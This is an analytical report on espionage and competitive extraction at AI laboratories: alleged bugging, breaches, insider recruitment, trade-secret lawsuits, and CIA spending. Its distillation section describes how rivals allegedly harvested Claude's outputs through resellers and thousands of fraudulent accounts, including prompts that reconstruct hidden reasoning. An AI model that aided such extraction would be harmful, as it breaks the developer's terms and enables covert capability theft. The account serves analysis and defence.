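Prosecutors also have records of what he allegedly asked an AI chatbot. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026) lists requests about building a continuous recorder, making it start when someone speaks, adding Wi-Fi and encrypting the memory card. He returned to the room on 5 October to check the device, according to a BBC report that Dnews republished in Greek as *Υπάλληλος της ΑΙ κατηγορείται ότι «φύτεψε» συσκευή καταγραφής σε αίθουσα συνεδριάσεων*. The same day, he left a bag unattended elsewhere in the building. OpenAI's security team opened it and found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

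Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Officials nevertheless presented the arrest as a national security matter. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats". Alfozan's lawyer pointed out that prosecutors had not accused his client of stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

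Most of the public evidence about Saudi Arabia's possible role comes from arguments over bail. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited Alfozan's frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reports that they also said a member of the Saudi military had booked and paid for a flight for Alfozan's wife and son. These claims matter a good deal in judging whether he might flee, but they are weaker evidence about why he allegedly planted a recorder. We would expect such contacts if he worked for the Saudi state, but a well-connected Saudi might have them anyway, and a government may help a citizen in trouble abroad even if it had no part in what he did.

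On 19 October Alex Tse, the magistrate judge handling bail, refused to release the engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI's headquarters, citing the risk of flight. In mid-November prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign state, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November Tse said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" and ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew.

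Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that prosecutors disclosed new evidence at the same hearing. Investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of which allegedly captured OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. This does not necessarily contradict what prosecutors had said a week earlier. An engineer may have had a legitimate reason to hold some confidential material, and finding it on his computer does not prove that he stole it or gave it to anyone.

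The release order is the latest reported ruling, but it may since have been revoked. Prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to revoke it, citing the defendant's extensive communications with Saudi officials, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

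If the allegations are true, little about the operation looks professional. The recorder, which OpenAI called "sophisticated", was built around a thumb-sized circuit board that anyone can buy, made by the Chinese company Seeed Studio. Hobbyists in many countries use such boards, so its origin is not evidence for or against China's involvement. A capable intelligence agency would probably have supplied better equipment and told its agent not to ask a chatbot for help or leave his identity card beside a spare recorder. This makes a well-run state operation less likely, but it does not rule out a clumsy one, or a man who hoped to find a buyer later. Nobody has publicly established a motive.

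OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about files, but a microphone in that room could have picked up a research result, a release date or the terms of a deal without anyone accessing a file.

### An intruder in OpenAI's staff forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. OpenAI did not announce the breach. The New York Times reported it in July 2024, citing two unnamed people, who said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

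OpenAI executives told employees about the hack at a staff meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and that they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. After the newspaper's report, an OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed the incident and said the company had dealt with it and told its board.

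The intrusion is fairly well established, but the intruder's identity is not. OpenAI believes he acted alone, but it did not call in the FBI, so nobody with the power to subpoena records tested that view at the time. There is no public evidence that he worked for a state either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI after the breach, later wrote a memo warning its board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets, but the memo does not show who the hacker was.

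A thief can also learn about methods without reaching the most protected systems, because engineers discuss their work wherever it is convenient, including on the forum. The public does not know how much discussion of methods the hacker saw.

### Strangers at the playground

Much of the recent reporting concerns approaches to individual employees. The Wall Street Journal's article of October 2026 opens with a scenario from OpenAI's staff training, which readers could easily mistake for a real incident. In it, a stranger with a child befriends an OpenAI employee at a San Francisco playground, asks about the employee's work, and turns out to be a spy.

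According to people familiar with the training, OpenAI warns its staff that outsiders may offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings. In one of OpenAI's stories, a foreign service sent a blonde woman with champagne to the hotel room of an American diplomat in Russia, then a red-haired woman when he declined, and then a young man. The warnings are good evidence that the companies take the risk seriously, but not of how often anyone has tried such tactics on an AI researcher.

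The New York Times published something closer to a measurement in December 2026, when a Google security employee estimated that suspected honey traps, in which someone uses romance or sex to get close to a target, had nearly doubled in a year. The employee was in a position to see internal reports, so the estimate is more useful than an outsider's impression, but it still covers only suspicions. If employees reported half of all odd encounters one year and nearly all of them the next, the number would almost double without any change in what spies were doing. Training courses and a widely publicised arrest can lead people to report more. The significance of a doubling also depends on whether it started from five cases or five hundred.

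*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing with the US stock market regulator, which states that people seeking employment under false identities have already targeted the company. A statement that this has happened is stronger evidence than a warning that it might. Companies warn of every risk they can think of in such filings because investors can sue over an omission, but investors can also sue over a false statement. The applicants' motives are less clear. North Korean workers have taken remote jobs at many American companies under false names, largely to earn wages for their government, and an AI company with high salaries would attract them even if it had no secrets.

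Foreign states do recruit insiders in Silicon Valley. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users connected with critics of the kingdom in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the court sentenced him to 42 months in prison. Twitter was not an AI laboratory and Abouammo took no technology, but the case shows a government paying an insider at a technology company for customer data. AI laboratories now hold large amounts of customer data, and it is often intimate.

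Constantin writes that prosecutors have also charged a Russian with stalking employees of Palantir, a data-analysis company. That case resembles the playground scenario more than anything yet proved at a frontier laboratory.

Some of the strongest statements in these reports come from people who sell security services. Randy Watt, whose firm conducts security assessments for companies, told the Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He may be right, since those caught are presumably a minority of those who try. But "half a dozen" is a figure of speech, and the ratio of caught to uncaught spies at AI companies is unknown.

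### Testing Jacob Coxon's "90% sure"

Jacob Coxon was a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026 with public warnings about the speed of AI development. He told the entrepreneur Patrick Bet-David on a podcast that Chinese spies had already infiltrated both companies. Asked how sure he was, Coxon said "90% sure", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

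Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, has criticised the claim, and there are reasons to doubt the number. Coxon has worked at both companies and can describe how they screened and supervised people like him. He says that vetting was minimal, though Anthropic told the Financial Times that its vetting is strict. Even if the companies were easy to infiltrate, that would not show that anyone had infiltrated them. A researcher would not normally see the results of security investigations, and NDTV reports no name, incident or document that supports his figure.

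Coxon's claim is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because one spy at each company would make it true. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 employees, each with an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of secretly working for Chinese intelligence. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 92%. If each employee's chance is 1 in 20,000, the result falls to about 22%. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the intelligence services has a good basis for choosing between the two rates. The true probability could be 90% or much lower, depending almost entirely on a rate that Coxon has no obvious way of knowing.

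A broad definition of "spy" would raise the figure, because it would include an engineer who once answered a few questions from an official out of worry for his parents, as well as a trained officer whom Beijing has placed in a research team. Contact like the engineer's must be far more common, and a person could reasonably be 90% sure that it happens while doubting that there are any trained officers at all.

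Coxon also warns that insiders would let Beijing steal models whenever it liked. Theft on demand would require much more than one spy among thousands of people. The spy would need access to the weights, or to someone who had it, and a way to move a very large file without setting off an alarm. Someone could accept Coxon's first claim and still think this one unlikely.

We think his opinion deserves some weight because he saw two laboratories from the inside, mainly on how seriously they checked their staff. It should not count as a measurement. The same goes for the view of Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI that the laboratories are "almost certainly" penetrated. If both opinions draw on what worried employees in San Francisco tell one another, they are not independent, and the second adds little to the first.

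### No confirmed theft of weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. Ding took documents about infrastructure, the 2023 intruder took the contents of discussions, and OpenAI has found no sign that Alfozan accessed its weights. Insiders told Harris and Harris that states regularly steal leading models, but these reports remain anonymous and unconfirmed.

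Weights have leaked in other ways. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of an older model. The public learned of both leaks because the people responsible published the files, which a spy service would not do.

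The lack of a confirmed case could mean that nobody has succeeded, or that any success has stayed secret. The laboratory may not know about a theft, since copying a file leaves the original in place. If it does know, it may prefer not to tell investors and customers. American intelligence officers might find the stolen model on a foreign network and keep quiet to protect their source. Several of RAND's experts knew of major state attacks, most of which had also stayed secret.

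A small calculation shows how much the silence should change someone's mind. All the numbers in it are invented. A sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that some state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and a more worried observer thinks there is an 80% chance. Let *p* be the starting estimate and *d* the chance that a theft, if there had been one, would by now have become public and been confirmed. If there had been no theft, we assume that there would certainly be no confirmed case. Bayes' rule then gives the revised probability of a theft, after learning that there is no confirmed case, as

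*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

| Chance that a theft would have become public (*d*) | Sceptic, starting at 10% | Worried observer, starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 78% |
| 50% | 5% | 67% |
| 90% | 1% | 29% |

The lack of reported thefts is strong evidence if thefts nearly always become public, and even the worried observer should then think that a theft probably hasn't happened. If thefts rarely become public, the record barely reduces the disagreement between the two observers.

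The calculation also shows that a lack of known cases can never make theft more probable, because it is at least as likely if there has been no theft as if there has. This rules out the common argument that the lack of known cases shows how skilled the thieves are. The worried observer's estimate falls in every row, though only slightly in the first. Anyone who ends up above 80% needs other evidence, such as a credible witness or a stolen file.

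The known cases suggest that *d* is well below 90%. Google, which has one of the best security teams of any company, took about a year and a half to notice an employee copying documents into a notes application. The press did not report the OpenAI forum intrusion until more than a year after executives had told the whole staff. By contrast, OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room within about two days, and the public knew two weeks after that. These are only three cases, all eventually discovered, so they probably make detection look better than it is. An operation by a leading state would be harder to find than any of them.

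The value of *d* also depends on when the theft took place. A theft in 2023 has had three years to come out through an indictment, a defector, a leak to a reporter or a dispute between former colleagues, while one in November 2026 has had almost no time. The lack of public reports is therefore stronger evidence about GPT-4 and its contemporaries than about the models a spy service would most want now.

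## Judging what competitors take through hiring and distillation

The public record shows more about what competitors take than about what spy services take, because a company that thinks a rival has stolen from it can sue. The accused is sometimes a frontier laboratory itself, as when xAI and Apple each sued OpenAI over secrets that their former employees allegedly brought to it. A rival can also learn from a laboratory without hiring anyone, by distilling its model. Much of this is ordinary competition, and the lawsuits are a good guide to which conduct goes beyond that.

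### What a departing employee may take

California law lets employees leave for a competitor, even in large numbers. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School said that OpenAI had broken no law by hiring hundreds of Apple employees, but would have a problem if they had taken confidential documents and OpenAI was using them. The employees were free to take their skills to OpenAI, but may not have been free to take secrets they had memorised.

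Companies often bring such claims under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law that lets the owner of a trade secret sue. The owner has to show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant wrongfully acquired, disclosed or used it. To win against a new employer, the owner generally also has to show that the employer knew, or had reason to know, that it was getting a secret the employee had no right to reveal. A company can therefore have a strong case against a former engineer but no case against the firm that hired him. Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v. OpenAI lawsuit* quotes Tishler, a litigator, as saying that suspicious timing, aggressive recruiting and even downloaded files are not enough on their own.

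### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former researcher Xuechen Li. It alleged that he had admitted stealing secrets about its model Grok to take to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) temporarily restricted Li and gave xAI early access to evidence. That September xAI sued OpenAI, which had recruited several xAI employees.

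In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the second suit, writing that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself", as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft*. She gave xAI until 17 March to amend its complaint, according to the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026).

xAI's new complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Li had worked on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for Grok 4. xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in that area, asked him to present a past project, and put its own specialists in the audience. His slides allegedly covered xAI's training recipes, which of them had worked best, and what had gone wrong. The first slide carried the words "confidential material".

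Lin dismissed the case permanently on 15 June, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. The first of her two main reasons was that xAI had not alleged facts from which she could infer that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets. Asking candidates about past work is routine in hiring. It was unclear whether Li had shown the slides or how much detail they contained, and the engineers could have taken "confidential" to refer to his agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment private. When asked in other litigation whether he had shared secrets with OpenAI, Li had invoked his right against self-incrimination, but even if he had shared them, his silence could not show what OpenAI knew.

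Lin's second reason affects more companies. She wrote that even if OpenAI had known, xAI alleged only that OpenAI had passively received the information, and "acquiring" a secret under the Act requires active conduct. On this reading, a laboratory would not be liable if its engineers listened to a rival's training recipe, provided that they had not sought the secret and did not use or disclose it.

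At this stage a judge asks whether the alleged facts, if true, would make a valid claim, so the dismissal doesn't establish that Li took nothing or that OpenAI learned nothing. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), so the rule about passive receipt may be overturned. In July, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal fees.

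The case also shows how hard it is for a laboratory to find out what a rival has done with its secrets. xAI had asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence in other litigation, and Lin replied that it should have finished investigating before it sued. But the best evidence of use is on the rival's computers. Even with access to those computers, a claimant would have to prove that the rival used the stolen method, which Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* calls one of the thorniest questions in such cases. Nobody can read a training recipe off a finished model's weights, so the claimant would have to look for copied code, training records, or messages in which engineers discuss where an idea came from.

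### Apple and OpenAI accuse each other

Apple sued OpenAI less than a month after Lin's ruling. The dispute is about consumer devices, not AI models, but it gives a better idea of what a viable claim against a laboratory looks like.

Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) names two former employees. Chang Liu, an electrical engineer, allegedly kept an Apple laptop after leaving for OpenAI in January 2026, used a login fault to get into Apple's shared folders, and downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks. Tang Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, allegedly told job candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to their interviews. Apple also alleges that OpenAI had a supplier carry out a secret metal-finishing technique after misleading the supplier into thinking Apple had agreed.

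Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026) contrasts xAI's complaint with Apple's. xAI described a company that listened to a presentation, whereas Apple describes one that sought secrets through an executive. Apple also had better evidence when it sued. It had its own server logs and messages that employees had left on Apple laptops, so it did not need OpenAI's records to begin.

OpenAI denies the allegations. It says Tan told employees not to use other companies' confidential information, and that Apple is presenting ordinary job interviews as theft. OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* also says the company wishes Apple had raised the matter before suing. Apple says it wrote to OpenAI in February and got no answer. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though a letter raising general concerns may not have mentioned the specific claims.

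At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. OpenAI then promised not to use the disputed information while the case continues, and to collect copies of data from 14 employees' devices. The judge can enforce both commitments.

Judge Davila gave Apple only part of the early evidence it wanted. The Italian article *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026) reports that he ordered OpenAI's side to hand over its guides for interviewing Apple staff, presentations summarising those interviews, and Liu's chats with a former colleague. He saw a real danger that someone might destroy evidence. He refused, for now, to give Apple access to OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and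 batteries, and he found Apple's definition of "Apple Originated Information" too vague to act on.

On 27 November OpenAI and its hardware subsidiary filed counterclaims. They allege that an engineer who left Apple for OpenAI and returned six months later sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts, then presented OpenAI's plans to Apple executives. Libnanews' *Industrial secrets* (2026) counts 12 counterclaims, including eight from Liu and Tan and some about pressure on suppliers. CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports a further allegation that Apple sets up departing employees to be accused of theft. Apple denies obtaining OpenAI's secrets through the engineer. If the court follows Lin's reasoning, OpenAI will have to show that Apple sought or used the files, the same requirement that protected OpenAI in June.

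According to *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026), neither company has proved theft, and the trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027. A judge who expects to grant an injunction is assessing the case provisionally, on partial evidence.

Injunctions can also rest on claims other than theft. The start-up iyO won a preliminary injunction against OpenAI on a trademark claim, and the court barred OpenAI from calling its hardware "io", according to MacTech's *Federal court issues preliminary injunction against OpenAI* (2026). iyO has also accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, but the injunction is not evidence for that accusation.

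### How distillation works

A competitor can distil a model without meeting anyone who built it. If he wants his own model to write better code, he collects or invents programming tasks, perhaps tens of thousands, and sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. An outsider has to buy access, and if the laboratory has barred him, he may go through a reseller or open accounts under false names.

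He saves each question with its answer, then filters the collection because his model will otherwise learn the teacher's mistakes too. He can run the programs and discard those that fail, check calculations against known results, and remove duplicates and refusals.

Finally, he trains his own model, the student, to produce the teacher's answers. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the teacher answered question *x* with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, … *y*ₙ, training adjusts the student's weights *θ* to reduce

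*L*(*θ*) = −Σ ln *p*_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁).

Here *p*_θ is the probability the student gives the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. If the student gives that token a probability of 5%, the token adds about 3.0 to the total (−ln 0.05). If training raises the probability to 60%, the token adds only 0.5. After many adjustments the student tends to answer as the teacher would, including on similar questions that were not in the collection. A laboratory that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to every other possible token, which a customer usually cannot see in full.

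The teacher can also mark the student's answers, and training then pushes the student towards answers that get higher marks. This way, a competitor uses the stronger model's judgement and may not need to copy its text.

Distillation gives a competitor much less than a copy of the weights would. A competitor that collects 16 million answers averaging 1,000 tokens has 16 billion tokens, or about 64 gigabytes of text at four bytes per token. A model with a trillion parameters has more than 60 times as many weights as that, and many different sets of weights would give the same answers. The competitor does not learn how the laboratory trained its model or on what data. It also needs a reasonably good model of its own to start from, and that model improves mainly at the kinds of task the competitor asked about.

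Unlike stealing weights, distillation does not require a competitor to get anything past the laboratory's security, because the model's answers leave as ordinary traffic to paying customers. A limit on outgoing data that would slow the theft of a terabyte file would therefore not stop distillation.

### Anthropic's allegations against three Chinese companies

In its post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running distillation campaigns against its model Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used resellers. According to Anthropic, one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with other customers' requests.

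| Company | Exchanges | What it allegedly wanted | How Anthropic linked the traffic to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision | Data attached to the requests matched public profiles of senior staff |
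| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools by AI agents | Data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy programmer might match, so the accounts would have looked suspicious mainly as a group. Anthropic says it saw variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

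The evidence is stronger for some companies than for others. MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges. Anthropic says it was watching MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training. It also says that when it launched a new Anthropic model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. That looks like systematic collection, although a company testing its rivals would also be interested in a new release.

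DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges. A developer could reach its total of 150,000 in ordinary testing by putting 1,000 questions to a model 150 times. The content of the prompts is stronger evidence of distillation than their number. Anthropic says they asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Such reasoning is useful for training a model but not obviously useful for testing one.

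Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic published its conclusions but not the underlying records. Its post includes no reply from the three companies. Besides wanting to protect its product, Anthropic supports US limits on chip exports to China and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them. The allegations could still be true, and because they name companies and describe their methods, they are easier to rebut than vague ones. They are one party's account, but we think they are probably right about systematic collection, at least by MiniMax.

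### OpenAI's letter and the House report

On 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic's post, OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China. According to Just Security, the company told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. Similar accusations against DeepSeek from two competing laboratories, each about its own systems, are stronger evidence than one accusation, although the two companies exchange information about such threats and share an interest in restraining Chinese rivals.

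Broader allegations then reached Congress. *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), published on 20 November by the House Select Committee on the CCP, announced the results of the committee's investigation with the House Homeland Security Committee into American companies' use of Chinese AI models. One of the joint report's five findings is that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". In the same finding, the committees criticise American firms for helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. The two chairmen write in the foreword that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs.

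If federal investigators reached that conclusion from their own evidence, it is important support for the laboratories. The public cannot tell how independent the evidence is, because the committees also consulted frontier AI developers and received classified briefings. The three companies that supplied documents were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees asked them how and why they were adopting Chinese models, and their files probably contain little about how Chinese developers trained those models.

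### How much capability changes hands

The claim that the companies collected outputs is easier to support than the claim that much of their progress depends on those outputs. Anthropic writes that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but its post offers no measurement. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the results. Only the accused companies could run this test with their own data, and they have little reason to publish the results.

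The value of the exchanges a competitor collects depends on their quality and how they are used in training, as well as their number. If a developer trains a model on ten trillion tokens of text, another 16 billion would add 0.16%. But a small number of good examples late in training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and a few thousand well-marked answers may be worth more than millions of routine ones.

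An example in the House report's foreword does not fit easily with the report's finding. The foreword cites an American developer's September assessment that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so Zhipu would have found it hard to distil through ordinary customer accounts. Zhipu may have learned from other American models, or had access that nobody has disclosed. But the simplest reading is that Chinese developers can do a good deal themselves and that distillation speeds them up, though outsiders can't yet say by how much.

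### Is distillation theft?

Politicians and some journalists call these campaigns theft. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the Chinese companies of violating "corporate law". Anthropic complained only that they had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported.

Trade-secret law is hard to apply to distillation. US law allows a rival to buy a product and work out how it was made, and a laboratory can hardly claim that an answer it sold to a customer was secret. Its case is stronger if the rival used false accounts, because the law treats misrepresentation as an improper way of getting a secret. Some laboratories also hide part of a model's reasoning from customers, so trying to reconstruct that reasoning comes closer to taking a secret. Anthropic says Moonshot attempted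 this.

A claim for breach of contract is simpler in principle, because the terms forbid what the distiller did. But the account holder who accepted the terms may be a reseller with few assets, and a judgment against a company in China may be hard to enforce.

Critics also object that the laboratories making these accusations trained their own models on other people's books, articles and code, often without permission. The laboratories reply that such training is legal. MBHB's *Apple v. OpenAI* (2026), a law firm's note, cites *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic* as establishing that training is "transformative fair use", which copyright law permits. This overstates the two rulings, which trial judges made on particular facts. In the Anthropic case, the judge approved of the training but not of the company keeping pirated books, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

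The objection has some force, because a laboratory that defends training on an author's book without her consent is in a weak position to call it theft when someone trains on its model's answers. It can still complain about the false accounts and the broken agreement, since those complaints don't depend on who owns the answers. The objection also doesn't affect whether DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did what Anthropic says, or whether a foreign military might benefit.

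On balance, secretly collecting a model's answers for a competitor through thousands of false accounts is commercial espionage in the ordinary sense, even if no court would call it theft of a trade secret. A developer who openly buys an account in their own name and trains a model on the answers has at most broken a contract.

### A test for new incidents

When a new case appears in the news, these questions will usually show what kind it is:

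1. **What did the competitor get?** If it hired people who brought only their skill, this is ordinary competition, however many left at once. Files, prototypes or the exact details of a secret method point to trade-secret theft. If it got only a model's answers, this is distillation.
2. **Did anyone use deception or break a promise?** Look for false names, hidden accounts, downloads after an employee resigned, or advice on avoiding the security team. A breach of published terms without any of these is a contract dispute.
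3. **What did the receiving company itself do?** Evidence that it asked for the secret, knew what it was getting or used it implicates the company. Without such evidence, the case may be only against the employee.
4. **Did a government direct the collection or knowingly receive the results?** A company's nationality doesn't answer this. If there is evidence of direction, treat the incident as possible state espionage.
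5. **Who has tested the claim?** A company's blog post is an accusation. A dismissal may mean only that the claimant lacked facts, and a preliminary injunction is provisional. A verdict after a trial is much stronger, though a judge can still overturn it.

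## Estimating what the CIA spends in a year

Competitors mostly get a laboratory's knowledge cheaply, by hiring its staff or buying its model's answers. An intelligence agency can spend far more, and the CIA's budget gives some idea of how much more. The US government keeps that budget secret, so any current figure is an estimate. We estimate that it was $18 billion to $26 billion for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), relying heavily on one document that leaked in 2013.

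### What the law makes public

The CIA gets its money through the National Intelligence Program (NIP), the US budget for national intelligence, which also funds agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA). Section 3306 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the president to publish the total requested for the NIP each year. Within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year, the director of national intelligence must also publish the total that Congress appropriated. The president can waive or postpone either disclosure. The section does not require a figure for any single agency.

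The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes very little beyond what the law requires. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives the total and rules out any further disclosure, except of appropriations that were never classified. The Senate Intelligence Committee explains in *Senate Report 119-51* that classification prevents it from revealing the details either.

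The 9/11 Commission recommended in 2004 that the government publish each intelligence agency's budget as well as the total, according to FAS's *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* (2013), but the law Congress passed in 2007 covered only the total. Lawsuits to force the release of spending figures have failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending*.

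A separate budget, the Military Intelligence Program (MIP), pays for intelligence that supports military operations. No statute requires the Pentagon to publish the MIP total, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that the defense secretary has disclosed MIP appropriations going back to 2007.

| Fiscal year | NIP requested | NIP appropriated | MIP requested | MIP appropriated |
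|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $67.1 billion | $71.7 billion | $26.6 billion | $27.9 billion |
| 2024 | $72.4 billion | $76.5 billion | $29.3 billion | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $73.4 billion | $73.3 billion | $28.2 billion | $27.8 billion |
| 2026 | $81.9 billion | $78.1 billion | $33.6 billion | $30.9 billion |
| 2027 | $81.9 billion | Not yet published | $50.0 billion | Not yet published |

The figures up to 2025 come from ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*. ODNI disclosed the 2026 NIP appropriation on 30 October 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* puts it $4.8 billion above the year before but $3.8 billion below the request. The years are not perfectly comparable, because ODNI said that its 2024 and 2025 totals included supplemental funding (money that Congress adds outside the regular budget) but did not say in its 2026 announcement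 whether that year's total did.

The military figures come from the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget* gives the 2026 appropriation. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives the $50.0 billion requested for 2027, which is 62% more than Congress provided for 2026. The department has not said what the increase is for.

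News reports often add the two programmes together and call the total the US intelligence budget. The combined request for 2027 is about $132 billion, roughly six times what the CIA probably spends, so anyone who compares a company's budget with that of "American intelligence" should check which figure is meant.

### The budget that Edward Snowden leaked

The only detailed source is the budget request for fiscal 2013, which Edward Snowden took while working as an NSA contractor and gave to The Washington Post. The Post published summary tables but withheld about 90% of the document because so much of it was sensitive.

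The administration asked for $52.6 billion for the whole NIP that year, of which $14.7 billion was for the CIA. Dark Reading (2013), a news site on computer security, listed what the three largest agencies wanted and some of the items within each total:

| | CIA | NSA | National Reconnaissance Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $14.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $10.3 billion |
| Computer network operations | $690 million | $1.02 billion | None listed |
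| Data analysis | $660 million | $650 million | None listed |
| General computer systems | $530 million | $1.59 billion | $840 million |

The National Reconnaissance Office builds and runs spy satellites, and the NSA intercepts communications. Many people had assumed that the NSA was the largest agency, so the size of the CIA's request surprised them. *‘Black budget’ Shows CIA Swells in Size*, an article by the news agency AFP in SecurityWeek, describes the request as nearly 50% larger than the NSA's, although the difference is 36% by the published figures.

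The CIA had 21,575 employees, so the request came to about $680,000 per employee. Even if pay and benefits had averaged $200,000, the staff would have cost only $4.3 billion. Much of the remainder evidently went on operations. SecurityWeek reports $2.6 billion for covert action, which included armed drones, payments to militias in countries such as Afghanistan, and attempts to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme. Another $2.3 billion was for human intelligence (recruiting and running agents).

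Only part of the CIA's total is a useful comparison for a laboratory worried about theft, which has reason to care about agents and hackers but not about drones and militias. Human intelligence and computer network operations together came to about $3 billion, a fifth of the CIA's request, and covered targets all over the world.

The total also leaves out intelligence that the CIA can get from other agencies at their expense, such as satellite photographs and intercepted calls.

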